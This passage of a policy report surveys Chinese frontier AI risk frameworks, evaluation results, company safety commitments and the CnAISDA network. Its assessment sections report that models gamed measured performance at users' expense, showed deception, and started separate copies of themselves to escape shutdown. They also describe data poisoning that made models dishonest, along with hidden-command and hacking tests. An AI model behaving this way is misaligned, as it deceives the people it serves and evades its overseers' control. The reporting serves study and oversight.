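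The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, such as a model making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome. The framework prescribes tests for biological risks, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skills used in biological research.

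A developer is supposed to judge a model by three factors: where people will use it, who or what could cause harm with it, and what it can do. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

- Green: routine release, with continued monitoring.
- Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release.
- Red: suspension of development, release or both until the risk falls.

Developers begin the analysis before training by estimating a planned model's abilities from the performance of smaller ones. The analysis continues with tests before release and monitoring afterwards. This process is much closer to a test for dangerous capabilities than the CAC's question banks are, but each developer decides whether to use the framework and which zone its own model belongs in.

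The laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 in July 2026. Many of its safeguards, for example checking users' identities or filtering their requests, rely on the developer keeping control of the model and stop working once anyone can download the weights. Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, therefore wrote a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

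The companion recommends testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model after retraining it to remove its safeguards, and setting lower capability thresholds than for models that stay on a company's servers. It adds a fourth factor, society's ability to withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable to release in one year but not in another, depending on the strength of defences against cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the factors together instead of setting a separate test for each. That may be sensible for a company, but a regulator would find such a threshold hard to enforce.

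Their example of the approach is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is good evidence that a Chinese developer will delay publishing weights for safety reasons. But the account comes from a document Z.AI co-wrote, and the company itself decided when the model was ready.

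### Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessments

The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published in the same month as the framework, applied the thresholds to 18 Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while helping to develop AI. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

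The latest full update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), is dated 15 February 2026. They selected 13 models available by the end of January. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and five were American, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The update covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but has no new biological or chemical tests.

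For cyberattacks, the researchers gave ten models hacking tools and 32 simulated targets, all built around real software vulnerabilities. Seventeen targets were single machines with one known flaw. Seven were groups of machines, most of them including some with no flaw, so that the model had to find the weak ones. Five required a chain of attacks from one machine to the next, and three were behind web application firewalls, which filter out malicious traffic. Each model had five attempts at each target. The scores were as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

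| Model | Single machine | Group of machines | Chained attack | Behind a firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
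| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Grok-4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Models that could break into a single machine often failed when they had to find the vulnerable machine among secure ones. None completed the longest chain of attacks, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine in it.

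The firewall results are unreliable because the report's text contradicts its table. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but the table gives three models a score equivalent to one success in three, and these scores count towards the overall scores. The text also calls Seed-OSS-36B the worst performer, although two models scored lower. A regulator would need to establish whether any model got past a firewall before using the results, since getting past a working defence is one of the more worrying abilities the researchers tested.

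The persuasion tests measured how far one model could change another model's stated opinions. Newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones, but a training method the researchers developed reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62 per cent. On deception, they found that contaminating only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

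The work on uncontrolled AI research focused on agents that build up their own memory and tools. Most of the models learned shortcuts from experience that raised their measured performance but left the people they were supposed to serve worse off. They also reused unsafe tools they had made. Safety reminders in the prompt helped only a little.

More reassuringly, four models became harder to trick with hidden commands when the researchers gave them instructions written by an AI agent. The researchers had let agents rewrite their own instructions after reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and used one agent's version. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate of such attacks fell from 53 to 33 per cent. However, 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety awareness, so the agents may have become more cautious because the forum discussed safety unusually often.

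In the self-replication test, an agent ran a service on a cluster of computers while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The best solution was to set up a separate copy that the process would not reach. In 18 of 21 configurations, the model started at least one new copy in some runs, but only seven configurations ever produced a separate one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, set one up in 70 per cent of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20 per cent, and made far more copies than it needed.

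The prompt in this test told each agent that its main task was to keep the service available, and the agent had the permissions it needed to make copies. An agent that started a new copy was arguably following instructions, so the test is weaker evidence of a desire to survive than it may appear. The published results also cover only the 18 models in the 2025 assessment, so they provide little evidence about models released in 2026.

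The summary table in the 2025 report assigned zones to the risks. The matching table in the 2026 update describes the experiments but gives no zones, so a reader cannot look up whether a model crossed a yellow line. A regulator would need that information for each model to make the zones binding.

The February results are also old for this field. Kimi K2 came second to last in the laboratory's cyber tests, but it is much older than Kimi K3, the model that got around the British test environment in August. In July Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

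### MIIT's benchmark

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, invited companies and experts to help it build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard testing platform to help companies comply.

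The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will use automated stress tests and human review to check for false statements, data leaks and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard that companies use for filing with the CAC. The centre probably intends to test models against that standard, though the matching numbers are the only evidence for this. If so, an MIIT body would be measuring compliance with a procedure that the CAC runs. This could help the CAC check companies' self-assessments, or let MIIT expand into the CAC's area of regulation.

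None of the six dimensions covers dangerous capabilities. Jailbreak testing comes closest, because someone who wants help with a weapon may need a jailbreak, but the result would not show how much the model could help once jailbroken.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The state-backed AI Industry Alliance, in which CAICT has a leading role, organised the commitments. The companies promised to assess the safety of models and services before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including through red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They also promised to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

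A revised version followed in July 2025, at a World AI Conference session convened by CnAISDA. It added a promise to strengthen assessments of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the text does not mention any weapon, test or threshold.

Five companies joined as new signatories to the second version, but some of the original 17 did not sign it, so it has fewer than 22 signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek as a notable absentee. Sources still usually give the original figure of 17, as China Daily did when summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026.

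There is little public evidence on whether companies have kept their commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, which would go beyond the commitments it signed, but it has not published the results. In October 2026 Colville reported that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing. Neither case shows that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since the CAC already requires an assessment before public release and companies may have their own reasons to test.

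AI Frontiers also found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the separate commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing their plans for managing severe risks. It found that compliance was patchy worldwide. Z.AI's framework of November 2026 goes some way toward meeting these commitments, but it is mainly guidance for developers in general rather than a statement of when Z.AI would stop its own work.

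### The gap between expertise and authority

These institutes know how to test models but cannot regulate them, while the bodies that can regulate them lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds the same gap in the United States.

The American counterpart to these institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also cannot block a release, and companies give it access voluntarily. But Asia Society identifies two American advantages. The centre's testers work closely with staff at leading AI companies, whereas CnAISDA seems to have good relations with Chinese developers but not to work as closely with them. The American nuclear laboratories have also evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Chinese institutes do not appear to have the same links to cybersecurity and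 biosecurity specialists, or to the police, that would let them test under controlled or classified conditions.

Legal power alone seems unlikely to close the gap in AI safety testing in China. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out biological risks and said it needed more detailed analysis of the threats. If the government ordered companies to provide their models, the laboratory could test more of them, but it would still need people who understand how someone might build a biological weapon.

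Technical experts have some influence over rules, as CAICT's work with the CAC shows. They can also reach the top leadership directly. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

TC260 dropped frontier risks while developing the filing standard. IAPS found that an early draft of the committee's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard, the first draft left those risks out, and the final standard has no category for them either. Experts had raised the subject with the committee, so ignorance does not explain the omission. The committee may have thought the tests too immature, or companies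 may have objected, but no public record gives the reason.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is only guidance, still covers risks from weapons and loss of control in version 2.0. The acknowledgments in that version include leading research laboratories and the most influential technical organisations close to the government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in the official Science and Technology Daily, also credits companies. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the commentary on the framework that appeared on the CAC's website. Version 2.0 came out two months after the laboratory's own framework, which covers the same risks. This overlap does not prove that TC260 took them from the laboratory, because the first version of TC260's framework had already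 included them in 2024.

In October 2026, MOFCOM and MOST proposed an export ban on AI with powerful hacking abilities. The proposal comes closest to putting this kind of test into binding law, because the ban depends on how often a system succeeds. No public document links the wording to an institute's results. But if the ban takes effect, officials will need someone to measure those success rates, and CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory already run similar tests.

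## CnAISDA: a network instead of a new agency

Several of the institutes that test Chinese models for severe risks also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025. China presents the association to foreigners as its AI safety institute, but membership gives these institutes no new authority over companies. The creation of CnAISDA is the best-described case of Chinese agencies competing over AI safety, although much of that account comes from unnamed people who spoke to researchers.

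Most of the detail comes from two accounts. Sheehan describes the contest in a footnote to his 2026 guide. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives a longer history and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The two accounts are not independent, since Sheehan commented on drafts of the longer one. Singer, Elmgren and Guest also wrote the AI Frontiers assessment of October 2025.

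### Pressure for a Chinese institute

China took part in the British summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. It also attended the Seoul summit of May 2024, but did not join the governments that agreed there to connect their institutes in a network. The United States then prepared to host the network's first meeting in November 2024.

According to Sheehan, foreign contacts in AI policy told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. He does not identify these contacts, who may not have spoken for the organisers. Some leading Chinese experts interested in safety then began urging the government to create an institute.

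Sheehan does not name the experts either. Singer and colleagues identify four people who were prominent in building CnAISDA:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan, the chair of MOST's expert committee, also advises the State Council. He was the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good.
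- Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and warned the Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

All four had good access to officials and a record of concern about AI risks. But no public account shows which of them approached which ministry, or what they proposed.

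The idea surfaced publicly in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised it on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. A month later the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set economic and social goals for the next five years, called for an AI *anquan* supervision and regulation system.

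The plenum's decision was only weak evidence that a Chinese institute was coming, though some observers read it that way. It mentioned the system alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation referred to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official in Jiangsu province later called for research on "frontier safety technology" in a *People's Daily* article, but he was interpreting the decision, not announcing how the leadership would carry it out.

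### Rival bids and a missed meeting

Rumours of a Chinese institute spread over the following months. Singer and colleagues report that several groups appeared to be bidding for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, dates the Shanghai group to July 2024 and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance to September. Other accounts say the Beijing institute was founded in February 2025, so it may have begun work before it was formally established.

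Zeng was involved in more than one of these efforts. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide describing a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AISI. The network's name is a direct translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name. The Internet Archive captured a website under the same Chinese name that month, though it named no people or organisations.

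Someone had therefore chosen the name, and probably the idea of a network, at least five months before the launch. Zeng may have been describing a plan that officials already favoured, or promoting his own, which they later adopted in a different form. In late October and early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart institute.

The public bids came from research institutes, but people told Sheehan that different parts of the government competed for control of the new body as the bureaucracy debated the proposal through the late summer and autumn. He does not say which parts. The NDRC, MIIT, MOST and the CAC could each have made a reasonable claim, but there is no public evidence that any particular one did. An institute can also seek national status without a ministry's backing. Zeng's, for example, works as a safety institute for the city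 of Beijing.

Chinese experts closely followed the planned meeting in San Francisco. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published a preview predicting that the meeting would lead global AI governance in a new direction. China was not among the network's ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions.

DigiChina lists three explanations for China's absence that observers discussed privately. Bureaucratic friction, or the lack of any precedent for such a body, may have delayed a Chinese institute. The organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. If friction was the cause, China missed a chance to attend because its agencies were competing. An institute would have made no difference if the organisers meant to exclude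 China anyway. Fear of embarrassment could have slowed a decision even if the agencies had agreed. The available evidence does not show which explanation is right.

### Why a network won

CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The summit's list of side events described CnAISDA as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. More than 60 experts attended, according to the organisers' account (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). Tegmark was among the speakers.

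The accounts suggest that officials considered at least three options, though no published record lists them: a single new national institute, national status for one of the existing institutes, and a network of existing institutes. Sheehan says that officials "eventually" chose an association of existing organisations over a single institute, which implies that they discussed both.

Singer and colleagues argue that the government chose a network mainly because a single institute would have raised one group above others with similar expertise and good political connections. A network let the government promote several of these groups and postpone deciding who should test frontier models in China. It also imposed no new duties on AI companies when the leadership wanted faster growth.

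Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by an attendee, is less favourable. It suggests that the loose structure reflected a lack of unified leadership among the research institutions, and that the government either had not decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. This is compatible with not wanting to favour one institution, but it makes the network look more like a way to postpone that choice than a deliberate design.

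Canada, France and India also built their counterparts from existing organisations, which probably made the choice easier to defend. France and India were not the original inspiration, because Zeng showed his slide about four months before they announced theirs in January 2025. A network was also quick to set up because it needed no new building, staff posts or legal powers. That would have been useful with the summit approaching, though no source reports that officials chose a network for this reason.

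A network avoids a choice between research institutes, but a ministry may still supervise it. If CnAISDA is under the NDRC, as people told Sheehan, the NDRC won at least part of the contest he describes, which conflicts with the explanation that nobody won. The NDRC might have been an acceptable supervisor because none of the member institutions belonged to it and it already coordinated AI policy. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two accounts.

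The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA began in Paris as China's counterpart to an AISI | Organisers' account and the summit's list of side events | Documented |
| Several institutes bid for the role | New institutes and websites; Singer and colleagues' interviews | The institutes are documented, their aims partly inferred |
| Foreign contacts said China needed an institute | Sheehan | Second-hand, with no names |
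| Chinese experts urged the government to act | Sheehan; Singer and colleagues | Good testimony, but private lobbying remains undocumented |
| Agencies competed to own the institute | People told Sheehan | Second-hand, with no agency named |
| The government wanted to avoid picking a winner | Singer and colleagues | Plausible inference |
| CnAISDA is under the NDRC | People told Sheehan and others; public support from an NDRC official | Probable, but the form of control is unknown |

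### The members and Tsinghua's role

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

| Institution | Type |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University |
| Peking University | University |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute |
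| CAICT | Research and testing institute under MIIT |
| CCID | Industrial research institute under MIIT |

Most of the network's members had appeared in IAPS's October 2024 survey, and three (CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI) were already evaluating models. The new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai that had seemed to be competing for the role were not members at the launch, although Zeng was one of the network's experts and his older institute at the Academy of Sciences joined.

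CCID was the least expected choice, because it had done little in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues say it may provide administrative support, since it coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. They say it may also represent the industry's interest in development among members more concerned with safety. With CCID, MIIT has two of its institutes in the network.

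The CAC has no affiliated body in CnAISDA, since neither TC260 nor CNCERT is a member. Members' findings can still reach the regulator informally, for example through CAICT, but there is no formal route through CnAISDA for them to inform a decision on whether a company may release a model.

Tsinghua University is CnAISDA's hub. The network's listed address and telephone number are there, and Yao, Xue and Fu work there. Academics often carry policy ideas into the Chinese government, and Tsinghua combines technical research with long experience of foreign partnerships, which makes it a convenient host for meetings with other countries' institutes. A university is also a less provocative choice than a ministry when several ministries want the role, though no source says this is why Tsinghua became the hub.

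Fu is CnAISDA's best-known public advocate, although its website did not list her when Singer and colleagues examined it. The day after the launch, she wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation. She also defended open-source AI against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Many leading Chinese models are open, so she was also defending a strength of China's AI industry.

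### Legal status, supervision and money

None of the published accounts cites a decree or regulation that created CnAISDA. In February 2025, DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, and Sheehan wrote in 2026 that it was not formally part of the government. However, several of its members are state bodies, and the organisers say it has government support.

The reported link with the NDRC has become more credible over time. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues mentioned it only as a possibility. By October AI Frontiers reported that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing. The official may have been Huo Fupeng, the head of the NDRC's innovation-driven development centre. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reported that he spoke at CnAISDA's main event in Shanghai that July. Sheehan then wrote that he and others had heard CnAISDA was under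 the NDRC.

A speech and a statement of support do not show that the NDRC controls CnAISDA. The NDRC might appoint CnAISDA's leaders, approve its positions or fund it, but it might also do little more than vouch for the network to other ministries. Sheehan reasonably treats the link as another sign of the NDRC's growing role in AI policy, but the link does not show that the NDRC gained a body that can test models on its behalf.

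In June 2025, outsiders could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, and AI Frontiers found the same in October. The British institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's members have their own researchers and money, so it can arrange presentations of serious technical work, but it cannot direct those researchers to test a particular model.

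CnAISDA also had no secretariat at its launch. Singer and colleagues suggested that the Tsinghua experts might form one later. There is still no public sign of a separate executive, and in July 2026 a Tsinghua institute published the account of CnAISDA's latest major event on its own website.

### A network in Chinese, an association in English

CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, leaves out "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

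The order of the two goals makes political sense. Xi often speaks of balancing development and *anquan*, and the 2023 measures on generative AI call for equal emphasis on both. Singer and colleagues think the English name may stress safety for foreign audiences while the Chinese name keeps development first at home. This is an interpretation made without access to the discussions, but the difference is unlikely to be accidental.

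The word "association" is harder to explain, because the Chinese *wangluo* means "network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris supports this. Its Chinese text refers to the safety institutes and "research networks" that other countries have set up, which become "institutes and associations" in the English version. But the English version keeps "network" for a proposed international research network, so the translators seem to have reserved that word for international bodies.

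CnAISDA's English name varied at first. Fu called it a "Network" in her article, and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University used both "Development and Safety Association" and "Safety and Development Association" in its report on the launch. By July 2026 the Institute was using only the present name. The Chinese name conveys how loose the arrangement is better than "Association", which may suggest a membership organisation with a charter and officers.

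### What CnAISDA has done

The Paris document proposed the United Nations as the central forum on governance, while safety institutes would discuss shared risks and exchange good practice. It also called for scientific agreement on red lines, more spending on safety research, help for developing countries to test AI systems, and an international group of experts to identify and assess risks.

The two language versions differ slightly on catastrophic risks. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten humanity, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings about such systems. The English wording is more demanding, because with a threshold testers would know which results should cause alarm. The Chinese text is a little firmer on dangerous models, because it calls for the means to stop their distribution and operation, while the English text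 says that the international community should be "able to curb" them.

CnAISDA held its largest event on 26 July 2025, a plenary session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference. According to AI Safety in China, this was the conference's first plenary to focus on AI safety, and the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Four Turing Award winners took part (Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson), along with Huo from the NDRC and a deputy mayor of Shanghai. CnAISDA's panels at the conference also covered technical ways to verify international agreements and the risks from interactions among many AI agents.

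Companies' revised safety commitments came out at the same session. CnAISDA provided the occasion and the common name, but CAICT, an MIIT institute, kept the relationship with the companies. CAICT led the release, with representatives from Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, and said it would work with the companies to carry out the commitments through disclosure and testing, both as a CnAISDA member and as the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance.

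The network was still active a year later. On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed evening discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. More than 70 people attended, including science and technology officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands.

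The talks were mostly about how to evaluate AI. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating tests of frontier models. He named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards and what role safety institutes should have.

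This event was smaller and more technical than the 2025 plenary. The organisers' account names no Chinese government official among the speakers. Ministries may have lost interest, or the organisers may simply have wanted a frank discussion among specialists. The account reports no joint test, shared standard or new commitment.

### Its value as a convener

The first argument for CnAISDA is that it gives foreign institutes a single point of contact. Before 2025, an institute that wanted to discuss frontier risks with China had to choose among a dozen or so organisations and guess which had official approval. Singer and colleagues argue that a single contact could help even if CnAISDA adds no new capacity. The 2026 event shows that foreigners do use the network, and that it can bring people from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea into a technical discussion with Chinese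 testers. All four countries were founding participants in the international network that China was absent from. However, most of this evidence comes from the organisers, and conference delegates do not necessarily represent their government or its safety institute.

CnAISDA may also have helped its experts gain influence at home. Singer and colleagues point to the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, which called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership. The timing is suggestive, but the Third Plenum had asked for a supervision system before CnAISDA existed, and these experts had access to senior officials long before the launch. Official interest in safety could have led to both CnAISDA and the Politburo's language.

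Observers question what membership in CnAISDA adds. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the other members tested models before they joined and would presumably continue if CnAISDA disappeared. Sheehan writes that several members and leaders have significant roles in testing and policy, but that it is unclear whether CnAISDA has any power beyond theirs. AI Frontiers concluded in October 2025 that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks. It also noted that the plenum had called for a supervision system, while the government had so far created a platform for engagement.

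Both views are largely right because they concern different functions. CnAISDA gives foreign specialists a recognisable Chinese counterpart and gives Chinese specialists a reason to compare methods. It adds almost nothing to domestic oversight, and there is no public evidence that the government has asked it to do more.

This also limits what we can learn about Chinese agencies from the 2024 contest. If they competed for an institute, they could mainly expect foreign contacts, status and perhaps a claim to future work. Agencies that wanted that kind of institute might be reluctant to take responsibility for one that could delay a leading company's model and be blamed for the delay.

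### The prediction that WAICO would replace it

In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), then still under discussion, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China had begun promoting WAICO at the same Shanghai conference where CnAISDA held its plenary. The prediction made sense because the premier publicly supported WAICO and CnAISDA had no staff.

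Foreign minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other countries (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). CnAISDA held its closed discussion there two days later. Afterwards the organisers still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world, so WAICO's creation had not ended that role.

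It is too early to say more, because WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from a European standards project in China. WAICO's members are governments, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, while CnAISDA was built to deal with safety institutes, many of them in countries that have not joined WAICO. An intergovernmental organisation cannot easily act as China's national institute in a joint test with Britain or Singapore.

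WAICO could still draw money, officials' attention and the experts' time away from CnAISDA. If WAICO were replacing it, CnAISDA would probably hold fewer events, or WAICO would set up its own technical group and invite foreign institutes to work with that instead.

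## Who speaks for China abroad

CnAISDA gives foreign safety institutes a contact in China, but it cannot make promises for the Chinese government. Ministries and senior leaders do that, and a different official or ministry has taken the lead at each major meeting since 2023.

Agencies have reasons to want a place in these talks. Officials who attend learn what other governments know about dangerous models and can report it to leaders they might otherwise rarely reach. If the talks produce a commitment, the agency that negotiated it can argue that it needs staff and powers to carry it out. These motives are an inference, because no public account describes ministries competing to take part. The closest account is of the 2024 contest to run a Chinese safety institute, which also began with a foreign meeting.

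Foreign talks also show that China lacks a single body able to discuss frontier model testing and then act on what it learns. Sheehan finds that the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power in the Chinese system, while those with power often have neither the experience nor the inclination to talk to foreigners. He would want the CAC present to discuss mandatory testing, MOST for the long-term course of the science, MIIT for industrial standards and the NDRC for AI policy as a whole.

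### Four meetings, four leads

| Meeting | Who led for China | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| British AI safety summit, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at MOST | Science |
| Talks with the United States in Geneva, May 2024 | The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Relations with the United States |
| Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Industry |
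| Talks with the United States, September 2026 | He Lifeng, vice premier | Finance and trade |

Wu is a former AI scientist, which suited a summit about AI risks. Zhang ranks much higher, and China probably sent him to Paris more because it considered the summit important than because he oversees the industry ministry, MIIT.

Accounts differ on who represented China in Paris. Sheehan names Zhang, while Asia Society writes that a MOST vice-minister has periodically represented China at meetings on AI safety, "including at Paris in 2025". Both could be right, since Zhang, as a vice premier, could have brought a vice-minister with him. Asia Society may also have confused Paris with the British summit. Neither account cites a delegation list, so MOST's role in Paris remains unconfirmed. Even if a vice-minister attended, Zhang would have been the more senior official.

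The makeup of the Geneva delegation is easier to establish because China's official account of the talks listed the participants. Sheehan gives them in the original order: the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body for foreign policy. The list includes the four main bodies competing over AI policy at home, but the order differs from the one on domestic rules. The CAC, which usually signs those rules first, came fourth. MOST came ahead of the NDRC, reversing their order in the State Council's usual list of departments. The Chinese side may have seen the talks as mainly about science, or MOST may have sent a more senior official. The party commission came last despite outranking the ministries, so the order was not a ranking of political power.

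The list did not include the two security ministries, the armed forces or any institute that tests models. The American side had a similar gap. Its leaders were an official from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Sheehan believes the Commerce Department also took part.

Asia Society blames this lack of technical expertise and authority for the Geneva channel not surviving the change of American president in 2025. That seems too confident, because a new administration might also have dropped a channel staffed by engineers. But the talks did produce little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

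### The foreign ministry's AI coordinator

By mid-2026 the MFA had made the head of its Department of Arms Control its coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan expected this department to run any MFA-led delegation, and thought it would be an improvement on the regional department that had run the one in Geneva.

The ministry's reasons are not public, but some are easy to guess. The North American department manages relations with particular countries, while AI comes up at the United Nations, at summits and in talks with many governments. Arms control officials are also used to negotiating about dangerous technology with rivals who do not trust them. An agreement on AI incidents would raise questions familiar to them, such as what each side must disclose and how the other side can verify it.

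The choice could also push the talks in an unhelpful direction. Arms control treaties cover weapons that governments own, but private companies build and sell most advanced AI models. Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work for talks about testing and releasing commercial models. It adds that which body each government puts in charge of the dialogue will show how that government understands the problem.

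The coordinator can make Chinese diplomats present a consistent position but has no authority over domestic agencies. The coordinator also did not lead the 2026 dialogue with the United States, because the two countries put it under their trade talks.

### The dialogue in 2026

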